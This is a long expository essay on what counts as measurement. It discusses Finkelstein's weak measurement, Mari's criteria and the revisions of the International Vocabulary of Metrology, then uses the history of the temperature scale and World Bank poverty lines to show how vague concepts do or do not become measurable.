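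He is less certain about school examinations. A mark may be objective and empirical, but it is unclear what it measures apart from performance in that examination. It is also doubtful whether marks do more than rank students, and if they don't, their averages are meaningless. Weighted sums are worse, because somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose one student gets 80 in mathematics and 50 for an essay, and another gets 55 and 70. With equal weights, the first student is ahead by 65 to 62.5. If the essay counts for 60 per cent, the second is ahead by 64 to 62. Finkelstein says that this subjectivity "probably disqualifies" the combined marks as measurements.

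Utility, the degree to which an outcome satisfies someone's aims, is his other doubtful case. When a company scores three sites for a factory on cost, transport and local skills, the totals reflect the managers' priorities rather than a property of the sites. Finkelstein (2003) states in *Analysis of the Concepts of Measurement, Information and Knowledge* that such value models are not measurement. He was more hesitant in 2008, allowing that a utility score might measure the decision-maker's judgement. But he objected that this judgement is arbitrary and follows no empirical law, and concluded that utility is probably not true measurement. He put measures of quality and of organisational performance in the same group, which would exclude most league tables of hospitals and universities.

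These decisions are hard to reconcile with what he accepts as measurement. A loudness judgement is also a report of something in one person's mind. He could answer that listeners' judgements follow regularities and managers' priorities need not. But preferences also show some regularities, which psychologists study by experiment. A price index contains chosen weights, like a combined examination mark, yet he treats national income as a measurement, though one with problems. The better defence here is that statisticians take the weights from surveys of what households buy, whereas an examination board decides its own.

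### Problems with the distinction

"Weak" groups together failures that have little in common and need different remedies. Disagreement about what intelligence is requires a better concept, not more data. When listeners are inconsistent, the remedy is more trials or more listeners. Mohs hardness requires an instrument that gives more than a rank order, and a theory of how materials deform. Sorting people by first language may involve little doubt, and it is weak mainly because labels support so few conclusions. Someone told only that a measurement is weak does not know whether to distrust the result, avoid averaging it or ask what it is about.

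The strength of a measurement is also a matter of degree, because concepts can be more or less clear and theories more or less adequate. Finkelstein admits that nobody has developed a measure of this strength that covers so many kinds of symbols and relations. His four features give only a partial order. Intelligence scores do at least as badly as Mohs hardness on every feature and worse on two, so they are weaker under any weighting. Loudness judgements do worse than Mohs hardness on their concept and their relations but better on the other two features. Deciding which of these two measurements is weaker requires choosing how much each feature matters, which would be similar to the examination board's choice of weights.

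The line between empirical and conventional concepts is even harder to maintain. Statistical offices group industries partly by observable similarities, such as the materials companies use and what they make. First language, an example Finkelstein accepts, itself depends partly on convention. Speakers of Hindi and Urdu understand each other in everyday conversation, but censuses count them as speaking two languages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conventionalists hold that measurement operations help shape what a quantity term means, which would make even length partly conventional.

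The admissible transformations of a scale suggest a way to repair this. The choice between the metre and the foot is a convention, but it doesn't affect which rod is longer or by what ratio. Changing the weights of an examination can reverse the order of two students, and redrawing the boundary between two industries can reverse which of them employs more people. A convention is harmless if every reasonable alternative leads to the same conclusions. This test explains why Finkelstein is suspicious of combined marks and industrial codes. But it also counts against the measurement of poverty, which he accepts as weak measurement, because moving the poverty line changes who is classed as poor.

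A more radical objection is that some weak measurements are not measurements at all. Michell holds that to measure is to estimate the ratio between an amount of a property and a unit. Only properties with a quantitative structure have such ratios, and whether intelligence is one of them is an empirical question. On this view, calling an intelligence test a weak measurement assumes that it is a measurement, which it may not be. *On the philosophical foundations of psychological measurement* (Maul, Irribarra and Wilson, 2016), which uses Finkelstein's contrast between hard and soft systems, reports that by some traditional criteria nobody may yet have measured a psychological attribute. Finkelstein's definition lets researchers discuss such tests without first settling that dispute, but readers may overlook the qualifier "weak".

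*A structural framework across strongly and weakly defined measurements* (Mari and Wilson, 2015) describes a single process for strong and weak measurement, from designing an instrument and choosing references to calibrating the instrument and reading off a result. A temperature and a place on the Mohs scale can both result from this process, so the strength of a measurement does not depend on whether someone has followed these steps.

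### Counting the growth of science

Researchers still use Finkelstein's terms. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) adopts his wide definition and classes most measurements of science as a worldwide system as weak. Its data come mainly from Web of Science, a large database of publications. The number of papers grew by 5.5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2021, about as fast as university research spending and faster than the number of researchers.

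A count of papers is a strong measurement of the number of papers in a database, because anyone who applies the same rules gets the same number, and counts can be added. It becomes a weak measurement when it is used to measure how much science has grown, because a paper may report a discovery or a minor variation on earlier work, and no theory gives the amount of knowledge in an average paper. Whether a measurement is strong therefore depends on the measurand as well as the procedure.

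Their productivity figures show how much the choice of concept matters. Papers per researcher rose 65 per cent, from 2.0 to 3.3 a year, but have levelled off since 2015. Papers per unit of university research spending have fluctuated around the same level since 2003 or 2004. Science therefore became much more productive if productivity means output per person but not if it means output for the money spent, and more complete data would not settle which meaning to use.

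Tijssen and colleagues also grade how measurable 27 forces that drive science are. They rate one as high to medium, seven as medium, 14 as medium to low and five as low. Resources such as people and money rank highest, and academic norms and political legitimacy are among the lowest. They present data on only four of the 27. The table comes close to the scale of strength that Finkelstein lacked, but they call the grades subjective and base them on general impressions and a quick look through the literature. Grades that depend on who gives them fail Finkelstein's condition of objectivity, so the table is not a measurement even in the wide sense.

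## What makes an evaluation a measurement: rival definitions across disciplines

Finkelstein accepted intelligence tests as measurement but had doubts about examination marks. Others draw the line elsewhere, and the dispute is about more than a word, because calling an opinion a measurement gives it prestige without making it more objective. Mari, in *Evolution of 30 years of the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM)*, points out that "this is a measurement result" carries a prestige that "this is an opinion" does not, even when both come with numbers.

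Mari calls any assignment of values to a property an evaluation. A surveyor's distance is an evaluation, and so is a manager's score of 7 out of 10 for an employee's attitude. In the 1930s, physicists and psychologists tried to agree on what else an evaluation needs to count as a measurement.

### Loudness before a committee

In 1932 the British Association appointed a committee to consider whether "quantitative estimates of sensory events" were possible. Its members ended up arguing over one example, the sone scale of loudness, which Stevens and Hallowell Davis published in 1938. To build the scale, a researcher plays a tone and asks a listener to adjust a second tone until it sounds half as loud. One sone is the loudness of a 1,000-hertz tone at 40 decibels, and a tone that sounds twice as loud is 2 sones. On the modern scale, loudness doubles about every 10 decibels, so the same tone at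 60 decibels is 4 sones.

The physicist Norman Campbell, who sat on the committee, had set out his requirements for measurement in a 1920 book. He used the term fundamental measurement for measuring properties that have a physical operation that behaves like addition. For example, two one-kilogram weights in one pan balance a two-kilogram weight in the other. Density has no such operation, since two lumps of iron together are no denser than one. But mass divided by volume is the same for every lump of iron, and this law between two additive quantities gives the density of iron a number. Campbell called this derived measurement.

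Loudness fits neither description. Nobody can join two sensations, and a law relating loudness to sound intensity would require numbers for loudness from some other source. A claim that one plank is twice as long as another is easy to check, but if a listener says that one tone is twice as loud as another, the only evidence is the listener's word. Listeners answer fairly consistently, which is a fact about hearing whether or not the numbers count as measurements, but this did not persuade the physicists. According to Mari, they kept to the traditional view of measurement, and the committee never agreed.

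Stevens replied with four types of scale, not all of which depend on addition. By 1959 he was defining measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events "according to rule, any rule". The sone scale meets this definition, but so does a school's practice of recording the last digit of each pupil's telephone number as reading ability, because any clerk who follows the rule will get the same digits. Stevens's scale types limit the arithmetic that the school may do with the digits, but his definition does not require them to have anything to do with reading. Campbell's conditions, by contrast, exclude Mohs hardness as well as loudness, since nobody can join two minerals to make a harder one.

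### Two questions about a definition

Later writers continued to disagree about several aspects of measurement. Among the definitions that Mari collected in 2013, an Italian physics textbook describes measuring as finding how many times a quantity contains a unit, while a handbook of industrial engineering calls it "a production process, the product being numbers". The mathematician Hermann Weyl held that the symbols used in measurement need not be numbers.

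Mari sorts the definitions by two questions. The first is whether a definition should constrain the process, for instance by requiring comparison with a calibrated standard. The second is whether it should constrain the algebra of the property, for instance by requiring that its amounts have ratios to a unit. The two questions are independent, so there are four positions. A length judged by eye has a ratio to a unit but involves no comparison with a calibrated standard, while a blood group has no ratio to a unit, however carefully it is tested.

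| Position | Constrains the process? | Constrains the algebra? | Is a length judged by eye a measurement? | Is a blood group a measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Physical tradition since Galileo | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Representational theories, with Stevens | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mari | Yes | No | Not without further checks | Yes |

In Euclid's *Elements*, one magnitude measures a greater one if a whole number of copies of it make up the greater. This relation holds between the magnitudes regardless of how anyone finds out about it. Euclid's account would therefore not exclude Mari's example of a person who looks at an object and declares from experience that it is 1.2 metres long.

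Physicists from Galileo onwards still based measurement on ratios but also required instruments. They made pressure, temperature and electrical quantities measurable by inventing new instruments. Mari thinks their position is probably too strict to extend to properties outside physics.

Mari's classification of the representational theories relies on Stevens's view that numerals may be assigned by "any rule". It fits Stevens better than it fits Suppes and Luce, who proved that numbers can represent the lengths of rods only if the rods meet certain conditions on how they are ordered and joined. Those conditions are algebraic constraints, although they allow different constraints for different scales and do not require ratios.

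Psychologists who use the Rasch model have also objected to Stevens's permissiveness. Many of them think order alone is not enough for measurement and look for at least an interval scale. They have no network of shared standards like the one behind the metre, so Mari sees them as returning to a Euclidean view of measurement.

Mari defines measurement by constraining the process and not the algebraic structure of the property. He found nobody who had taken this position earlier. He argues that people trust measurements, and pay for them, because of how they are carried out. The property's algebraic structure affects how informative a result is. A ratio scale is more informative than an ordering, but a wild guess in metres is also on a ratio scale.

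The position may not have been quite as unoccupied as Mari suggests. Finkelstein's wide definition requires observation and accepts classification by first language as measurement. Mari wrote the paper in Finkelstein's memory and presents his own criteria as a restatement of Finkelstein's.

### Objective and inter-subjective

Mari proposes that measurement results must be objective and inter-subjective. Objective results carry information only about the measurand, and do not depend on other properties of the object, on the surroundings or on the person measuring. Different people in different places and times will interpret inter-subjective results in the same way.

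A result can be objective without being inter-subjective, or the reverse. The unmarked thermometer in the beaker responded to the water's temperature and to little else, but someone without the calibration function cannot interpret its column of 115.7 millimetres. A well-calibrated thermometer hanging in the sun may show 31 °C when the air is at 24 °C. Everyone knows what 31 °C means, but the reading depends on the sunshine as well as on the air. Instruments achieve objectivity by filtering out such influences, and inter-subjectivity through calibration and traceability.

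Mari's criterion for objectivity is stricter than Finkelstein's, which requires only that the result not depend on who obtained it. A pupil's 13 right answers on a test meet Finkelstein's criterion, but if two of them came from knowing about cricket rather than from the ability being tested, the count does not meet Mari's.

When an experienced carpenter looks at a plank and says it is 1.20 metres long, the answer is inter-subjective, because the metre is the same everywhere. But it isn't objective, because it may depend on the light, the distance, the planks nearby and the carpenter's mood, and nobody knows by how much.

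Suppose somebody then tests the carpenter on 200 planks of known length, in varied light and distances. The guesses are 2 per cent too long on average, and after correction they scatter with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The next guess of 1.20 metres becomes 1.18 ± 0.10 metres (k = 2). The carpenter is now a calibrated instrument, though an imprecise one. The result is accurate enough to decide whether the plank fits in a van, but not to cut a door frame.

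The manager's 7 out of 10 is harder to defend as a measurement. It depends on the manager, and people at another firm would not know what a 7 means. No one can test the manager as they tested the carpenter, because there is no set of employees whose attitudes are already known.

A questionnaire can give results that are inter-subjective among the people who use it, provided that translators have kept the sense of its statements. Suppose a questionnaire on fatigue has 12 statements that patients accept or reject, such as "I was too tired to cook". Its makers try it on 3,000 patients, fit the Rasch model to the answers and publish a scale on which a certain patient scores 62. Any hospital can then look up what 62 means, for example that half the patients at this level accept the statement about cooking.

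Objectivity is the bigger difficulty. The makers can check whether something other than fatigue affects the answers to a statement by comparing patients with the same total score. If 60 per cent of those over 70 accept "I was too tired to climb the stairs", compared with 35 per cent of those under 40, stiff knees are probably affecting the answers as well, and the makers can drop the statement. This check can't detect an influence that pushes all 12 answers the same way, so a patient who exaggerates to get sick leave will just appear more tired. The carpenter's tester had planks of known length, but the makers of the questionnaire, like those of the reading test, have no such references.

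Mari requires only that a measurement be objective and inter-subjective enough for its intended use. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 patients to two drugs, without anyone knowing who got which, and compare the groups' answers to a questionnaire. Exaggeration will be about equally common in both groups, so it will matter little to the comparison. An insurer using the questionnaire to decide a single claim has no such protection against exaggeration. By Mari's criteria, the same questionnaire could therefore provide a measurement for the researchers but not for the insurer.

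This result is awkward because a kitchen scale still measures mass, even though it is useless to a pharmacist who needs 20 milligrams of a drug. Mari's condition combines two questions that metrologists usually keep separate, whether a procedure measures at all and whether it measures well enough. The condition is more convincing as a guide to which evaluations deserve the trust people place in measurements.

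### How metrologists agree on a definition

Four international organizations published the first edition of the VIM in 1984, and further editions followed in 1993 and 2007. The group that now writes it has up to two representatives from each of the JCGM's eight member organizations, plus a few experts. It had 19 members in January 2026, according to the JCGM, and Mari is one of them. The group works by consensus, which does not require unanimity. Mari explains consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important party. Drafts go to the member organizations for comment, and the group individually answered more than 700 comments on the 2004 draft of the third edition.

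The definition of measurement has changed less often than the editions.

| Edition | Definition of measurement | What people can measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | operations for "determining the value of a quantity" | properties that have a unit |
| 1993 | the same, but with "a value" instead of "the value" | properties that have a unit |
| 2007 | experimentally obtaining one or more values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity | properties that have at least an order |
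| 2026 draft | as in 2007 | as in 2007 |

The International Vocabulary of Metrology defined measurement in terms of "determining" a value in its first edition and "attributing" one in its third. Mari thinks this is the important change. Determining a value presupposes that it existed before anyone measured it, whereas one can attribute a value without assuming this. The newer definition also allows for several values, and the word "reasonably" accommodates the models on which every result depends.

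Mari's 2013 paper places the third edition halfway between Euclid and the physical tradition. But judged by his two questions, the edition seems to belong between the physical tradition and his own position, because it requires an experiment and requires only that the property have an order.

The first draft of the VIM's fourth edition, from 2021, added to the definition of measurement that the values come "together with any other available relevant information". JCGM's *Template for comments and convener's observations* (2023) prints the comments on this beside the working group's replies. ILAC, the international body for laboratory accreditation, objected that the sentence now seemed to describe a process that came together with information, and that the notes had grown from five lines to 13 for something as obvious as a measurement. Another commenter found it striking that the VIM defines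 what one intends to measure but has no term for what one actually measures. The group replied that this was an interesting idea that might cause confusion, and asked what the term would be. It rejected ILAC's objections at the time, but after consulting the member organizations it kept the existing definition in the ISO/IEC draft of 2026.

Existing wording has an advantage when decisions require consensus, and it also prevailed in the argument over how to define measurement uncertainty. The JCGM's other working group, which is responsible for the GUM, wanted the new edition to define uncertainty as a doubt. About 900 people attended a webinar on the proposal in July 2025, and about 450 answered the questions. Two thirds of those were in favour, but half, including some of those in favour, said they needed more justification. The two groups could not agree, and the draft keeps the older definition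 of uncertainty as a parameter.

### Blood groups and pain scores

Instances of a nominal property, such as a person's blood group, can be the same or different, but none is greater than another. The 2026 draft does not extend measurement to nominal properties. It uses the term "examination" for finding the value of one, and its new chapter on the subject has 20 entries, many of which mirror the terms for measurement.

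| For quantities | For nominal properties |
|---|---|
| measurement | examination |
| measurand | examinand |
| measured value | examined value |
| measurement uncertainty | examination uncertainty |
| calibration | examination calibration |
| metrological traceability | examination traceability |

Most of these terms come from a vocabulary that clinical laboratory scientists published in 2018. The JCGM had asked for only "a small number of new entries" on nominal and ordinal properties, but later instructed the working group to include many more.

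The JCGM also published the comments on the 2021 draft of this chapter, with replies. One commenter wanted to delete the chapter as unnecessary, arguing that if the VIM defined a quantity as any property whose instances can be compared by ratio, order or equivalence, blood groups would be quantities and determining them would be measurement. The group replied that the term "nominal quantity" would contradict a century-long tradition. Another commenter wrote that chemists and biologists already speak of qualitative measurement and understand each other, and that they often identify a substance by measuring quantities.

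Germany's national metrology institute and others suggested deleting the chapter for the opposite reason, arguing that examinations are not measurements and so do not belong directly to metrology. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry complained that the drafters were inventing terms nobody used, and it wanted to keep only four or five of them. When asked whether measurement should include nominal properties, the group replied that this was a strategic question it had settled with the JCGM.

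Oddly, the VIM counts a pain score as a measured value of a quantity but not a blood group, because only the pain grades have an order. By Mari's criteria, the blood group is much the better candidate for measurement. To find it, a laboratory mixes a person's blood with antibodies against A and against B and sees which of them make the red cells clump. The result depends on the blood and hardly at all on the technician, and "group A" means the same in Lima as in Oslo. A patient's report of abdominal pain as 3 out of 5 depends on the patient's temperament and memory, and nobody can tell whether another patient's 3 is the same.

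Arithmetic does not justify placing pain scores and blood groups in different chapters. A standard deviation requires differences between values, and there is no numerical difference between A and O, so a laboratory has to state its uncertainty about a blood group in some other way, for example as the probability that the group is wrong. But the gap between a pain of 2 and a pain of 3 has no defined size either. The drafters considered how to treat ordinal properties, such as pain, and decided to change as little as possible.

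Some commenters disputed what makes a property nominal. One proposed that ordinal scales are objective and nominal ones subjective. The working group replied that being nominal has nothing to do with being subjective, which is plainly right for blood groups. A note in the 2021 draft treated colour as something people can put in order, presumably by wavelength. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry called the note nonsense, because colour is a sensation and violet looks as if it lies between blue and red, although it is at the opposite end of the spectrum from red. The group deleted the note.

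The most important objection for psychology concerned ordinal properties. The introduction to the 2021 draft of the VIM stated that "a scientific community of stakeholders interested in ordinal properties was not found". A commenter responded by listing research, including psychometric studies in education and health since the 1960s. The group replied that the VIM covers basic terminology, not advanced topics, and postponed the matter to a fifth edition. The eight organizations in the JCGM represent metrology, standardization, physics, chemistry, clinical chemistry and laboratory accreditation. None represents psychology or education, where people use ordinal ratings every day.

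Voting on the fourth edition ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026. At the end of June, ISO's catalogue still listed the 2007 edition as current. The JCGM had decided in January that, if the members accepted the draft, it would consider only editorial comments before publication and leave substantive technical ones for a later edition. It next meets on 22 January 2027.

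## How a vague concept becomes measurable, and when it does not

Before thermometers, people knew about as much about hotness as they now know about pain. They could say that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much, and they disagreed about close cases. Temperature is now one of the best understood quantities in physics, but the first people who tried to measure it faced a problem that seems to make starting impossible.

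### The coordination problem

The thermometer's reading of 60.0 °C in the beaker depends on the assumption that mercury expands evenly as it warms. To test this, one would warm some mercury in equal steps of temperature and check whether it expands by equal amounts. But confirming that the steps are equal requires a thermometer that is already trustworthy.

The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang made this problem the centre of a 2004 book. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on it, states the problem in general terms. Someone who cannot observe a quantity X directly has to infer it from something observable, Y, by means of a law

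X = f(Y)

To find the function f that gives a quantity X from an observable Y, one needs matching values of X and Y, but the only way to get a value of X is to use f. Philosophers call this the coordination problem. A theory of heat does not solve it, because nobody can test the theory on real objects without some way of measuring their temperatures.

The choice of fluid greatly affects a thermometer's reading. Three thermometers filled with different fluids give different readings in the same bath, even if each was calibrated in melting ice and boiling water.

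| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

One way to define temperature is to choose a thermometer fluid by convention. If temperature is whatever a mercury thermometer shows, then mercury expands evenly with temperature by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes the choice look arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists have chosen standards based on evidence and replaced them with better ones.

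### From warm hands to fixed points

The first standard for temperature was human touch. If one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water feels cool to the first and warm to the second. The fluid in a thermoscope, a tube without a numbered scale, stands at the same height anywhere in that water. People came to trust thermoscopes because they agreed with touch in clear cases, such as snow and boiling water, and then used them to overrule touch in doubtful ones. Chang's principle of respect is that a new standard has to agree broadly with the old one, but not in every case.

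A numbered scale needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals listed in the slides included a candle flame, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a still hand could bear. A thermoscope is enough to test a proposal, because its fluid should return to the same height each time if the point is fixed.

The boiling point of water was hard to establish as a fixed point for thermometers because it varied with the conditions. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to settle the fixed points, and it found that the boiling point depended on air pressure and apparently on how vigorously the water boiled. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, suspected that dissolved air made water boil at a lower temperature. He spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the air, and the water then reached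 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at 100.0 °C in a metal one.

The committee recommended a standard pressure, and one of its members, Henry Cavendish, advised putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. Steam was much steadier, but around 1880 John Aitken showed that it too can cool below the temperature at which it normally condenses, without condensing, if the air contains no dust. The steam point had worked because ordinary air is dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) explains that scientists had to learn how to arrange vessels, pressure and instruments to keep the boiling point fixed, although they did not invent it.

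### Which thermometers agree with themselves

Fixed points don't determine what a thermometer should read between them. De Luc tried to work this out by mixing equal amounts of water at freezing and boiling point, which he took to give a temperature halfway between them. On his scale, which had 80 degrees between the two points, a thermometer should read 40 in the mixture. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers.

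De Luc's argument assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton denied this and thought the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. Followers of a rival theory of heat thought the mixtures must be cooler. Deciding between these views would have required a reliable thermometer.

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that thermometers of one type should at least agree with each other, because a single body cannot have two temperatures at once. He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, using an air thermometer as a reference.

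| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 150.4 °C | 149.8 °C |
| 250 °C | 253.0 °C | 250.1 °C |
| 350 °C | 360.5 °C | 354.0 °C |

All the mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 °C, but at 350 °C two of them differed by 6.5 degrees. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one filled at a pressure about 30 per cent higher than the other. They never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. The air thermometers agreed more closely because air expands about 20 times as much as mercury for each degree, so differences in how much the glass expands matter far less.

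Regnault's test could show that a type of thermometer was unreliable, but not that it was right. A thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas differed from the air thermometer by 3 degrees at about 320 °C. If two types had each been perfectly self-consistent but had disagreed with each other, the test could not have shown which was right.

### A scale that does not depend on a substance

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular fluid, and he based it on the theory of heat engines. An engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. For an ideal engine, with no friction or other losses, the share it turns into work depends only on the two temperatures. In 1854 Thomson therefore defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat passed on:

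T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice would give the ice 732 of every 1,000 joules of heat it took from the water. The absolute temperature of melting ice is therefore 0.732 times that of boiling water. If the two are defined to be 100 degrees apart, ice melts at 273 degrees above absolute zero and water boils at 373.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, but theory shows that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same temperatures. Real gases come close to ideal, and Thomson and James Joule measured the difference by forcing gases through a narrow opening, which would leave an ideal gas at the same temperature but cools most real ones slightly. According to their figures in NYU's slides, the air thermometer, which Regnault had chosen for reasons unrelated to engines, was wrong by at most 0.04 degrees between 0 and 100 °C, and by 0.4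 degrees at 300 °C.

The definition of the kelvin, the unit of temperature, changed too. In 1954 metrologists defined it by assigning 273.16 K to the triple point of water, at which ice, liquid water and vapour exist together. According to LNE, the French national metrology laboratory, that definition was hard to use below 20 K or above 1,300 K. BIPM's *SI unit* gives the definition in force since 2019, which fixes the Boltzmann constant, the factor linking temperature to energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

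This definition doesn't mention water or any particular instrument. As Gavioso, Steur and colleagues (2026), in *Dissemination of thermodynamic temperature by gas thermometry below 300 K*, point out, laboratories may use any method that they understand well enough. One is to measure the speed of sound w in a very thin gas of single atoms, each of mass m. With the Boltzmann constant k,

w² = (5/3) kT / m

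so the speed of sound gives the temperature T directly. Most laboratories still use a practical scale from 1990, based on fixed points and prescribed thermometers. It differs from the thermodynamic temperature by about 0.01 degrees near the boiling point of water and 0.05 degrees at the freezing point of copper, according to BIPM's *Updated Estimates of the Differences between Thermodynamic Temperature T and the ITS-90*.

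### Why the circle is not vicious

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose someone wants to know the temperature at which two liquids, at 20 and 80 °C, settle when mixed, and the true value is 40.00 °C. The mixing vessel distorts the result unless it is already at that temperature, which is not yet known. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway, at 50 °C, and measuring the mixture. If the vessel takes up a tenth as much heat per degree as the liquids, the result is 40.91 °C. Repeating the experiment with fresh liquids and the vessel at 40.91 °C gives 40.08 °C, and the next round gives 40.01 °C. Each round starts from a wrong temperature, but only a small part of the error carries over. If the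 vessel took up ten times as much heat as the liquids, each round would remove only 9 per cent of the error.

The correction to a gas thermometer depends on the true temperature, which nobody knows until they have made the correction. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier calculated the correction from the air thermometer's own reading, and could then repeat the calculation with the corrected value. At 300 °C the reading is off by 0.4 degrees, but by their formula, using it in place of the true temperature changes the correction by less than 0.0002 degrees.

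Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, also holds that the circle is not vicious. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring it?" cannot be answered separately, and people refine both answers together. This process looks unjustified only if one demands a starting point free of assumptions. It looks reasonable in hindsight, given present theory, and also from the position of the people involved, who had some standards and reasons to improve them.

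Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. In 1837 the physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which uses the electric current across a heated junction of two metals, and got −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that, according to NYU. Electric currents and the expansion of alcohol have so little in common that a shared error is unlikely. For some concepts, however, careful people can build several methods, each self-consistent, whose results never converge.

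### Concepts without a single core

The Austrian philosopher and sociologist Otto Neurath used the German word *Ballungen* (congestions, as in a crowded urban region with no clear edge) for most everyday concepts, which he thought were unlike the modern concept of temperature. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, describe a Ballung concept as a cluster of loosely related features. There is often no core that every case must share, and the features that matter depend on how the concept is being used. They contrast this with pinpoint concepts, such as age or mortality rate, which refer to one definite feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt count race, poverty, social exclusion and the quality of PhD programmes as Ballung concepts, and argue that a single metric cannot capture them without losing some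 of their meaning.

A concept can start out vague without being a Ballung concept, as temperature did. Hotness once covered how a thing feels, how long it stays warm and how much ice it can melt. Physicists split it into temperature, heat capacity and conductivity, and the laws connecting these quantities explain why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. In *Iterative Explication*, Elgin extends Chang's idea to concepts in general, arguing that people often sharpen them in steps, each of which prepares the next.

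Poverty is harder to split in this way. Low income, bad housing, hunger and lack of schooling often occur together, but no law lets anyone calculate one from the others. The sociologist Max Weber, whom Bradburn and colleagues cite as an influence on Neurath, argued that physicists can keep the concepts that work and drop the rest, while social scientists are supposed to help people with the concepts they already live by. If social scientists replace poverty with something easier to measure, they may no longer be studying what people wanted to know.

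Bradburn and colleagues set three requirements for a good measurement of any concept. The concept must be characterized clearly enough to settle what belongs to it and what does not. Its representation, such as a number, a ranking or a table, must suit the concept as characterized. The procedures must then produce values that fit the representation. For a mercury thermometer, the concept is temperature, the representation is an interval scale, and the procedures are the rules for using the instrument. The assumption that mercury expands evenly links the scale to the procedures. For poverty, the procedures are good and the representation is simple, usually the percentage of people who are poor, and most of the dispute is about how to characterize the concept.

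### Counting the poor

An absolute definition of poverty sets a line at a fixed amount of buying power. A relative definition sets it at a fraction of what is usual in the country, often 60 per cent of the median income. If five people live on 2, 4, 7, 9 and 20 dollars a day, the median is 7 dollars, so a line at 60 per cent of the median is 4.20 dollars and two of the five are poor.

| | Below $3 a day | Below 60% of the median |
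|---|---|---|
| Original incomes | 1 person | 2 people |
| Everyone's income doubles | none | 2 people |
| Only the middle person's income changes, from $7 to $5 | 1 person | 1 person |

Absolute poverty is measured against a fixed income, and relative poverty against a share of the median income. If all incomes double, absolute poverty can disappear while relative poverty stays the same. If the median income falls, relative poverty can halve although nobody is better off. Both definitions reflect something people mean by poverty, either going without necessities or being unable to live as others around them do.

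Even among absolute poverty lines, the choice of line can matter more than the quality of the data. The World Bank uses several, and converts them all at purchasing power parities, exchange rates based on what money buys in each country. ProPakistani's *44.7% Pakistanis Living Below Poverty Line* (2025) reports the share of Pakistanis below each line.

| Line, per person per day | What the World Bank uses it for | Pakistanis below it |
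|---|---|---|
| $2.15 (2017 prices) | extreme poverty, until June 2025 | 4.9% |
| $3.00 (2021 prices) | extreme poverty, since June 2025 | 16.5% |
| $4.20 (2021 prices) | lower-middle-income countries | 44.7% |
| $8.30 (2021 prices) | upper-middle-income countries | 88.4% |

Between $3.00 and $4.20, each ten-cent increase in the line puts an average of another 2.4 per cent of the population, or roughly six million people, below it.

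The worldwide count also rose when the Bank adopted the $3.00 line, a change that the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) attributes to new price data. The Bank's estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose by 125 million, and their share of the world's population rose from 9.0 to 10.5 per cent. These changes reflect both the new line and new surveys, including important ones from India, which the Bank added at the same time (World Bank, 2025). The new line was also higher than the old one after adjusting for inflation, according to an Our World in Data analysis reported by Sherwood News, so the "absolute" line was not fixed in real terms.

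New data alone had a smaller effect. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) estimated that 847 million people had been in extreme poverty in 2024, and by September it had lowered that estimate to 824 million. The choice of poverty line makes a much bigger difference. According to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a Peruvian news report on the Bank's latest poverty study, 811 million people live on less than $3.00 a day and 3.7 billion on less than $8.30.

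In *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*, the World Bank argues that its lowest line tracks those in greatest need, helps to focus scarce money and reflects how the poorest countries define poverty. These are good reasons for having such a line, but they don't make $3.00 a natural threshold. Hunger and illness become rarer as incomes rise, and nothing happens at exactly that income that could serve as a fixed point, as the melting of ice does for temperature. Counting people below a fixed line can also miss what a relative definition would show. Global consumption has risen 70 per cent since 1990, while people in extreme poverty have gained little, according to the Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*.

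Pakistan's four percentages don't disagree, because they measure different things, and their average would measure none of them. By contrast, the chip researchers assumed that the lines on a chip had one width, so when different microscopes and X-rays gave three widths for the same lines, they treated the disagreement as uncertainty. Bradburn and colleagues make the same distinction between two kinds of table. A table of results from several methods shows doubt about a single value, while a table of indicators for a Ballung concept doesn't assume that a single value exists.

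### A table or a single number

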